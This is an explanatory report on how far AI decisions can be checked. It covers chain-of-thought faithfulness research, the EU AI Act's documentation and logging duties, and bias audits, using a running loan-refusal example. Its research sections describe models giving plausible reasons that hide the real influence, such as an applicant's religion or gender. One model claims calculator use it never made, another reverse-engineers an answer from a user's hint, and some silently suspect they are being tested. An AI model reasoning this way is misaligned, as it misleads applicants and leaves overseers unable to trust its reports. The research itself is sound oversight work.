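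The scorers differed most on hints about the user's opinion, where the panel method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. The panel method alone found one in 883 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone did so in 2. Most of these texts mentioned the user's opinion, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not classify them as presenting it as a reason for the answer. The choice of scorer also changed the models' rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

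If a regulation required an acknowledgement rate of 80%, these models as a group would pass under the panel method and fail under the other two. DeepSeek-R1 would score 94.8% or 74.8% depending on the method, or 39% on the 2025 test, which also used different prompts and another version of the model. A regulator that sets a threshold therefore has to specify the scorer, the prompts and the kinds of hint.

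### Influences that nobody planted

Hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from the contents of a real file. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for rationalisation in prompts without hints. It asked models reversed pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and checked whether they systematically gave the same answer to both and justified each one. The leading models did this at low rates, from 0.04% to 2.17%. But this method catches only rationalisations that lead to a contradiction.

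*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test, in which seven language models acted as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another model suggested factors that might sway the decision and wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers counted a factor as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions in one direction by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

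Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one such pair, the applications differed only in a single sentence about religious affiliation. The stated reason for refusing one was the debt-to-income ratio, and the stated reason for approving the other was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look sensible in a file, but together they fail Ping's tests of both replication and fidelity, because the same finances and the same kind of reasoning led to opposite results.

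Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points, usually without mentioning gender, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts much more often than the others, but in loan cases it described them as irrelevant to the decision. The researchers counted even these dismissals as mentions. A model can therefore mention demographic facts often and still give a false account of what affected its decision.

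Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. Their method can find only factors that the suggesting model proposes. When they planted 40 secret biases in a model to test the method, it detected 85% of them. Like the counterfactual tests of single inputs, the method requires only the ability to run the model.

### Removing steps from the reasoning

Another kind of test edits the reasoning instead of the question. If an answer depends on the written steps, deleting one of them should change how likely the model is to give that answer. For a text with T steps and an answer a, a common measure is

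(1/T) Σ | P(a given the full text) − P(a given the text without step i) |

Suppose the lending agency's model wrote three reasoning steps and then gave a 0.9 probability of refusing the loan. Without the step about debt, the probability falls to 0.5. Without the step about income, it falls to 0.8, and without the step about time in job, it stays at 0.9. The measure is the average drop, (0.4 + 0.1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17. The step about time in job appears to have had no effect on the decision.

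A low score is supposed to indicate unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared the measure with human judgements of 633 reasoning texts in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* and found that it tended to rank them the wrong way round. Given one faithful and one unfaithful text, it correctly identified the unfaithful one about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is probably because a model that has really solved a problem can recover a missing step, while a rationalisation built around one answer fails without it. The step about the applicant's job might therefore have been redundant but not false.

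A language model that only read the texts did much better, scoring 78% on the full set of 1,303. It scored 83% when the answer was correct but 68% when the answer was wrong, and wrong answers made up 69% of the unfaithful texts. A lender cannot tell which of these figures applies to a refusal, because it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The comparison also depends on how people interpreted the texts rather than on direct observation of the calculation behind them.

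The difficulty of the task also matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that models often continue writing long after settling on an answer. A model may need written steps for a long proof but may well not need them to sort a file containing five facts. Results from hard mathematics would therefore be a poor guide to the lending agency's model.

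### Four tiers of access and four properties

Researchers often treat success on one of these tests as evidence of something the test doesn't measure. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* by distinguishing what an inspector can see from what she wants to claim.

They define four tiers of access. Tier I is the model's internal computation, including its *activations*, the numbers its parts pass to one another as it works. Tier II is the raw reasoning text. Tier III is a processed version of that text, such as the summary some providers release instead. Tier IV is the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortions. A summary, for instance, may remove the model's hesitations and make its reasoning look more coherent than it was.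 The applicant's letter is at Tier IV, and an agency that rents its model may have access only to Tiers III and IV.

They also separate four properties, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Property | What it means for the lending agency | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Somebody can see reasoning text | The text |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The text reflects the calculation behind the refusal | Measurements of activations, and interventions that change the decision |
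| Behavioural monitorability | A particular reader can detect a particular fault from the text and the decision | The reader's accuracy on new cases, against a simple baseline |
| Mechanistic localisability | Researchers can isolate a small part of the model that controls the behaviour | Interventions on that part with predictable effects |

Li and colleagues' study shows how a reader can be misled even with some internal evidence for a model's reasoning. A model they call DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for vulnerabilities. The researchers then fed its analyses back through it and trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from the model's activations whether the text contains a particular reasoning step. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But classifiers given only the words did about as well, so the probes may have detected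 the text the model was processing rather than how it had reached its answer.

The researchers then used *ablation*, which removes something from the activations and reruns the model. A probe for "this text identifies a vulnerability" defines a direction d in the space of activations. They replaced the activations h with

h′ = h + (μ − d·h) d

where d has length 1 and μ is the average value of d·h over other cases. This removes whatever distinguishes the current case along that direction and leaves the rest alone. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 when the researchers removed random directions instead. That is causal evidence, but it is weak. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only 36 of the 59 pairs had two readable verdicts to compare.

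A jury of three OpenAI models then received the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, it recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case it unanimously accepted a coherent explanation of a memory error that could not happen. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either. Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to do better, but that would not make the reasoning text more faithful.

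Their other study shows the reverse case, in which a reader succeeds although nobody has established that the reasoning text is faithful. They gave DeepSeek-14B 398 factual questions, and in one version of each, a professor endorsed a wrong answer. The model gave the professor's answer 112 times. GPT-5.4 then correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced set as swayed or not. But it also had the answer key, and a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test provides no evidence that the reasoning text helped.

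To find where the professor's endorsement acted, the researchers copied activations from a run without it into a run with it. They measured how far this restored the model's preference for the right answer:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the model's margin for the right answer over the hinted one. If the margin is 3 without the endorsement, −2 with it and 0 after the copying, then R is 0.4. Seven such tests did not identify a small part of the model that carried the endorsement's influence. The mechanism may be spread across the model, or the methods may be too crude to find it. About 73% of the reasoning texts in the selected cases mentioned the professor, but nobody could confirm that these mentions reflected how the endorsement had affected the model.

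Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about reasoning text to state which links the evidence supports: from model to text, from text to answer, and from both to the reader's verdict. Suppose the lending agency has shown that its staff can spot factual mistakes by comparing the text with the file. It could then justify using the text to catch such mistakes, but not presenting it as an account of how the model decided, because the agency has not tested the link from model to text.

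### What internal measurements can establish

*Circuit tracing* tries to follow how a model gets from an input to a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, using 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they mapped how the active features influenced one another. They then suppressed some of these features in the original model to see whether the output changed as they had predicted from the map.

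In one example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the map showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the map showed no sign of a real calculation. In a third, the user suggested that five times that cosine was 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" moved its answer away from 0.8.

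A court reviewing a refusal would want this kind of evidence because it concerns one decision and distinguishes a ground the model used from one it only wrote down. In the lending agency's case, researchers might show that the model would have approved the applicant if they had suppressed its internal representation of her religion. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier research in which representations of demographic groups drove hiring decisions.

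Regulators cannot yet routinely order such evidence. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. They also had a clear idea of what they would find, which an inspector investigating an unexplained refusal may not have. Their method could not show why the model paid attention to the user's suggestion. An answer can also have several causes at once. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it identified Texas and then Austin, but it also used a shortcut. If a refusal has two causes, the law must specify which counts as the reason.

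Newer methods produce output that is easier to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) described training one copy of a model to turn activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. The researchers judge a description by how closely the reconstruction matches the original. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the time the descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test, although its own text never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary use. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model does not always put such awareness into words.

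These descriptions can be wrong, however. Some mention details that do not appear in the conversation, and errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them with other methods. A close reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activations, but not that every sentence in it is true. The method also takes too much computation to apply to every token of a long text.

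In July 2026, Anthropic reported finding a small internal workspace in which Claude holds and manipulates ideas without putting them into words. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes a far larger volume of automatic computation beneath it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the one between people's accessible thoughts and the mental processing they cannot access. If that is right, a model could report everything in its workspace and still omit the automatic computation that made it favour one applicant over another.

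### When imperfect text is enough

Some researchers reply that reasoning text can be highly informative even if it is not strictly faithful. Li and colleagues accept that it is useful, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose religion decides 4% of a lender's cases and the model's text reveals this in one of every eight such cases. A randomly chosen file then has a 0.5% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one file does so is about 39% for 100 files and over 99% for 1,000. A regulator with access to many files could therefore learn a great deal from the text, even if it omits the true ground seven times out of eight.

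Reasoning text is good enough for deciding what to investigate. If it mentions an applicant's ethnicity, the regulator can rerun the model with that detail changed. It can also help catch factual errors, because anyone can compare it with the applicant's file. It may even satisfy ordinary review under *State Farm* if the agency adopts the text as its own reasons.

An applicant has only one file, so the calculation does not help her. The GDPR and American credit law require an explanation of her own refusal, and a text that is right about most applicants may be wrong about her. A lender also cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing out that the reasoning never mentions religion, because Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning usually didn't mention religion when religion changed the result. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes accountability as an account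 of how and why an action occurred, and a plausible text may explain neither.

Developers could try to train models to give better accounts of their decisions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose rewarding models when their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. A model that rejected an applicant might state that it would have approved her if she had been in her job for three years. It would earn the reward only if it approved her when the developer changed her file to show three years in the job.

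## Development files and logs under the EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems concern how firms build, test and manage them, and few concern individual decisions. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing firms, notes that the high-risk uses listed in Annex III to the Act include evaluating people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The bank's network is therefore a high-risk system.

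Most duties fall on the *provider*, the body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds a network for its own lending is both provider and deployer. Before using the network, the bank must write *technical documentation*, a file on the system's design, data, testing and controls. It must also complete a *conformity assessment*, a check of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. These duties start in December 2027.

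### What the bank must record

The table shows what the main articles require of the bank and what kind of evidence results.

| Article | What the bank must do | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify risks, reduce them, and test the network against limits chosen in advance | Development-level process evidence, plus outcome evidence from the tests |
| 10, data governance | Select, prepare and check the data for training and testing | Development-level process evidence |
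| 11, technical documentation | Write the file and keep it up to date | Both kinds, since the file includes test results |
| 12, logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Decision-level process evidence, if the log includes inputs and scores |
| 13, information for deployers | Write instructions on purpose, accuracy and limitations | Development-level process evidence, plus the declared accuracy figures |
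| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that a person can monitor it and override its results | Development-level process evidence |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | Outcome evidence for accuracy and robustness, mostly process evidence for security |
| 17, quality management | Set procedures and assign responsibilities | Development-level process evidence |

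Risk management starts with the harms the bank can reasonably foresee, for example that the network will refuse too many good applicants from group B because of their postcodes. The bank might remove postcode from the inputs and test the network again. Article 9 of the Act requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defined beforehand. This stops a bank from seeing a 9% error rate and then setting the limit at 10%. Article 9 therefore requires outcome evidence, but it doesn't prescribe a particular outcome. The bank still chooses the limit and makes the initial judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

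The law firm CMS summarises Article 10 as requiring data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The bank's data cover only past loans to applicants it accepted. It would have to explain why these people are sufficiently representative of everyone who applies.

The bank also cannot check for bias by comparing groups of applicants unless it knows who belongs to each group. The 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, added an Article 4a that lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The provider must record why other data would not be enough. It must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects applicants' privacy but may prevent a later investigator from repeating the comparison.

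*Annex IV*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the file must contain. The bank must describe what it designed the network to optimise, its main design choices and the reasons for them, and how it obtained, labelled and cleaned the data. It must report accuracy for specific groups of people and the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. It must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system, and include test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Small and medium-sized firms may provide this information in a simplified form.

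The bank is its own deployer, so its developers would give the instructions required by Article 13 to its lending department. Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee, but it does not require a person to review every refusal. The file would describe the override function and who may use it. An inspector would need the logs to find out whether anyone had used it.

Article 15 is the closest of these provisions to a performance rule. It requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions (European Commission, *Article 15*). It sets no minimum, so whether 80% accuracy is "appropriate" for lending is debatable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

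In practice, a duty to make a system perform well can easily become a duty to document its performance. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, includes yes-or-no questions on whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could truthfully answer yes to these questions even if the results were poor.

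According to the European Commission's *Article 17*, a financial institution that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law satisfies most of the article's quality management requirements. It still needs procedures that meet the AI Act's own rules on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

### What a file can establish

Suppose the file contains a report dated 3 March 2027 and signed by the head of credit risk. The bank ran version 4 of the network on 2,000 past loans that it had kept out of training. The network would have approved 1,500 of them, and 90 of those borrowers had defaulted, a rate of 6%. This was below the 8% limit the bank had set in January.

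An investigator could learn from this report that the bank ran a test, which loans it used, what the result was, and who approved the test. If the bank kept the loans and the weights, she could repeat the test. The file is also evidence of what the bank knew. If a signed report from March showed unusually high error rates for group B, the bank could not credibly claim in a later lawsuit that it had been unaware of the problem.

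She could not tell from the report whether this was the right test. A low default rate among approved applicants does not show whether the network refused people who would have repaid. A network that approved only the 100 safest borrowers would probably have an even lower default rate but be far worse for applicants.

A reader of the file also cannot be sure that it is complete. Suppose a bank's network is so weak that it has only a one in ten chance of passing a certain test, and the developers run the test on ten separate samples of loans. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the bank files only one passing report, everything in the file may be true, but the file will still mislead. This would break the law, because Annex IV requires *all* test reports, but a reader has no obvious way to notice that nine are missing.

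The file also explains little about individual refusals. Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic and the relevance of its parameters. The bank could fill in this part by listing the five inputs and stating that it trained the network to predict repayment.

### What a log can reconstruct

Logs are the Act's main source of evidence about particular decisions. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after launch, and monitor its day-to-day operation.

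Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit systems, so the bank has to decide whether to log the five inputs. The aai-institute recommends recording input and output data, timestamps, expected outputs and changes that users make.

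A useful log entry for the refused applicant would contain the time, the version of the network, the five values it received, the score of 0.46, the cut-off of 0.50 and the result. An investigator could check whether the bank had used the correct cut-off and compare the eight months in the log with the applicant's employment contract. The investigator could not tell from the entry alone why those five values produced 0.46. To find out, she would have to rerun the network with altered inputs, which she could do only if the bank had kept that version's weights.

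*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that when a person takes part in a decision, records of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are not sufficient, because many serious failures come from how people delegate work and oversee it. For example, if a log records that a loan officer confirmed a refusal at 10:42, an investigator still does not know whether the officer had read the application.

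The Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years but the logs for only six months, unless other law requires longer. Banks must keep both with the records they hold under financial services law, which may set a longer period. Other firms could easily still have the documentation of how they built a system after deleting the logs that show what it did to a particular person.

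Even with good records, a rerun may not reproduce the original score. One ordinary cause is a change in the inputs. If the bank's software calculates time in job from the applicant's start date, a rerun a year later will give the network 20 months instead of eight. The bank therefore has to log the values the network received as well as the applicant's form.

Another cause is a change in the weights. If the bank has since retrained the network and discarded the old version, training again on the same past loans would not normally recover it. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, so two runs end with different weights and may give the same applicant different scores.

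Small differences can arise even with identical inputs and weights. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the most common format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics chips split long sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary between chips, between software versions, and sometimes between runs.

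This hardly matters for the bank. A small network on the same machine with the same software will normally give exactly the same score, and a different machine might change it by less than a millionth. That could alter a decision only if the score was within a millionth of the cut-off, so the applicant with a score of 0.46 would still be refused. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 10,000 × 0.000002 = 0.02 applications a year would be that close to the cut-off, or one every fifty years.

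Language models are much harder to rerun. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ. Many services also choose tokens partly at random, and a supplier may withdraw the version used for the decision. If the public lending agency used a language model, it would have to log the complete prompt and output when it made each decision, because it might not be able to reproduce the output later.

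### Who reads the file

Nobody outside the bank would check the network's compliance before launch. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns most Annex III systems, including those for credit, hiring and education, to a procedure called *internal control*. Under this procedure, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its own quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and checks its design and development process. The bank would then sign a declaration of conformity and register the network in an EU database.

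The alternative is assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products against EU law. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can require it. Their providers may choose internal control instead if they have fully applied the relevant official standards. They must use a notified body if no such standards exist or if they have applied only part of them. For systems intended for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

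AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in the law on those products, which often involves a notified body. The 2026 amendment confirms that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers who apply official standards assess their own products, they may still do so, provided they also apply standards covering the AI Act's requirements.

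Under *Annex VII* of the EU AI Act, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and where relevant it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can require more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can also inspect the provider's premises and must carry out periodic audits. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, on a reasoned request, and after it has exhausted all other reasonable means. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

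Someone outside the bank may later read its file. A *market surveillance authority*, the public body that enforces the Act in a member state, can demand the documentation and the data. For a bank's lending systems, this is normally the bank's financial supervisor. The authority can also request the source code if it needs the code to assess conformity and other tests have proved insufficient. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation too, but since the 2026 amendment their requests under the Act go through the market surveillance authority. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask the bank directly. The applicant has a right to an explanation but not to the file.

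A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider planned them in advance and described them in the file. The Commission may also move credit scoring and other Annex III uses to the notified-body procedure without new legislation. In doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

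### Standards and the new timetable

The requirements in Articles 9 to 15 are broad, so the EU relies on *harmonised standards*, technical documents that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, to make them concrete. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that conforms to it has a *presumption of conformity*. An authority must then assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless it can show otherwise.

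The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, and the standards organisations missed both that deadline and a later one of August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management systems, appeared that month and that the rest were still under development.

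This first standard concerns process and would help the bank very little, because financial services law already covers most of the bank's quality management duties. The standard would not create a presumption that the network was accurate or that the bank had chosen suitable data. Without standards on those subjects, Annex IV requires the bank to describe in detail how it met each requirement, and an authority may disagree with the bank's approach.

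Missing standards were one of the EU's main reasons for postponing the duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since late July 2026, also cites delays in setting up national authorities and the risk of much higher costs. The revised Article 113 moves the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

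The amended Act also contains a large exception for existing systems. The Act applies to a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank launches its network in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, it may never have to write the file. The public lending agency would have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, because the exception is only temporary for systems intended for public authorities.

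It is unclear whether routine retraining would end the bank's exemption. Retraining would keep the network's layout and purpose but might change every weight. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which broadly means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A bank could argue that training on newer loans does neither, and a supervisor could answer that new weights can change who gets a loan. The rule gives the bank some reason to launch early and then avoid improving its network, an incentive the legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

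### Software that checks compliance or collects evidence

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 tools meant to tell firms what the Act requires and studied 12, including one from the Commission. Eight were questionnaires, and the rest were chatbots or programs that analyse a model's outputs or documentation. The researchers ran six invented cases through each questionnaire, which produced 48 reports. The cases included a system for screening job applicants, which is high-risk like the credit network, but none concerned lending.

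The reports usually gave a risk level and a list of duties, but often did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, although the duties depend on it. Their recommendations tended to repeat the law rather than specify who should produce which document. The reports covered risk classification better than data governance, robustness or cybersecurity, where a firm needs more technical help. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are suitable only for early orientation and may create a "false sense of compliance". This danger is serious because one of the sites attracts an estimated 344,000 visits in a month.

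Another kind of program records evidence while developers train a model. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) complain that most teams write risk registers and slides by hand, separately from the code, so the evidence is months old when an auditor requests it. They adapted OSCAL, a format the US standards institute NIST developed for cybersecurity controls. A compliance officer writes the checks and thresholds in a policy file, and the software applies them when a developer runs the training script.

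The software also traces the code, lists the software components, and records *hashes* of the data and the finished weights. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. An investigator could use the hashes to confirm that the weights the bank uses today are the ones it tested in March, but not to judge whether the test was any good. She would also rely less on the developers' memory or honesty about what they had run.

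Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the software on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. The model was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. Before training, the software compared age groups in the data and got a ratio of 0.286, well below the minimum of 0.50. It recorded a failure and opened an item for someone to fix. The developers then reweighted the records to reduce the difference between men and women. Afterwards, the model's results for the two sexes differed by 1.2 percentage points, and its accuracy was 79.5%. The researchers left the age problem for a later round.

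The gender check shows how much still depends on people. The software recorded a pass because the ratio in the data was 0.818, just above the minimum of 0.80. But the paper also gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would have failed. Someone also set the minimum at 0.80 for gender but 0.50 for age. The format has fields for justifying such choices, so a regulator could at least challenge them. The lead author works for the company that makes the software, and nobody has yet shown that the approach works in a bank with a large model and a reluctant compliance department.

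### Costs and the complaint about paperwork

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking conformity would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together these come to 5% to 9% of the system's value. Deployers would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where appropriate.

These figures assumed that firms already did some of the work. A study for the Commission estimated about €29,000 per system for a firm that started from nothing. It put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The bank would avoid much of the quality management cost under the concession for financial institutions, but a small company selling its first hiring tool might not. All the estimates predate the final text and the delays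 to the standards, so they are only a rough guide to what firms will pay.

Critics doubt that the results will justify the expense. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real", since they mainly provide more time. Critics also complain that the Act mostly produces paperwork. A bank can hire consultants to write an excellent risk assessment for a mediocre network, and under internal control no outsider has to check the assessment against the network before the bank starts using it to reject applicants.

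The cost estimates suggest that this complaint is only partly right. Documentation and record-keeping accounted for about €4,400 of the €29,000 in the Commission's study, and robustness and accuracy accounted for about €10,700. If firms spend in roughly those proportions, most of the money will go on engineering and testing.

A better reply is that files make later investigation possible. In the humanities grants case, the judge could reconstruct the selection only because the officials happened to keep their spreadsheets and keyword lists. Such records are more likely to survive when a firm has a legal duty to keep dated test reports and earlier versions of its documentation. The firm can also be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request.

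This reply depends on someone checking the files. If supervisors examine a few banks every year and rerun some of the tests, the other banks have a reason to keep honest records. If nobody ever asks for the files, it makes no difference to the applicant how carefully they were prepared.

### Model-risk guidance for American banks

American banks have kept similar files for years without an AI law. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses or bad decisions from models that are wrong or misused. In April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with revised guidance, which is not binding and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would apply to a credit-scoring network but not to a chatbot that made the same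 decisions.

The basic method is to have competent people who did not build a model try to find fault with it. They examine whether its design makes sense, then compare its predictions with how the loans performed. Like the EU's Article 9, this combines development-level process evidence with outcome evidence, but it puts more emphasis on who does the checking. Under the EU's internal control procedure, the engineers who trained a model could in principle also assess its conformity, although other banking rules may require some separation.

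American bank examiners can also read the model files during routine supervision, without waiting for a complaint. But their guidance mainly concerns the bank's safety. A network that wrongly refuses many reliable applicants from group B could still predict defaults well among the loans it approves, and the bank might lose very little money. The examiners would have to find that problem under fair lending law, using different tests.

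## Statistical audits of outputs

An examiner who suspects that the bank's network wrongly refuses applicants from group B can start by counting its decisions. For this she needs only a list of each applicant's group and the network's decision, not the weights, the development file or any refusal letters. Anyone with the same list can repeat her count.

An auditor has to choose which outcome to count, and that choice can greatly change how the groups compare. A lender that approves 98% of group A and 96% of group B has nearly equal approval rates, but it refuses group B twice as often as group A.

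The result of an audit also depends on which stage of the process it examines. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam to screen employees for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The agency then promoted 23% of its Black candidates and 14% of its white ones, and argued that this final result was a complete defence. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument because the law protected each Black candidate who had failed the exam. An audit of promotions alone would have missed the gap in pass rates.

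The examiner also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. American lenders often have no record of this, because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask about race or sex outside mortgage lending. Analysts then estimate an applicant's group from surname and address.

With good records, the examiner needs only simple arithmetic. The bank approved 3,600 of 6,000 applicants from group A, or 60%, and 2,000 of 4,000 from group B, or 50%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so group B's ratio is 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83. Estimating applicants' groups tends to make such a gap look smaller. If the examiner assigned a random 10% of each group to the wrong group, she would calculate a ratio of 0.87.

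She can judge whether 0.83 is a cause for concern by comparing it with a threshold. The best known is the *four-fifths rule*, from hiring guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines told enforcement agencies to generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The bank's ratio would pass. But the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

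### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires audits of this kind for some hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an *automated employment decision tool* to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has conducted a *bias audit* of the tool within the past year. The law doesn't cover lending, so the bank would have to comply only if it used such a tool on its own staff or job applicants.

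The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out different calculations for tools that select people and for tools that score them.

For a selection tool, the auditor calculates the impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In DCWP's worked example, 2,571 people apply to several employers that use the same tool. Women have a ratio of 0.979, and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84. But Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, because the tool selected 7 of the 17 who applied, compared with 52.2% of white men. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate.

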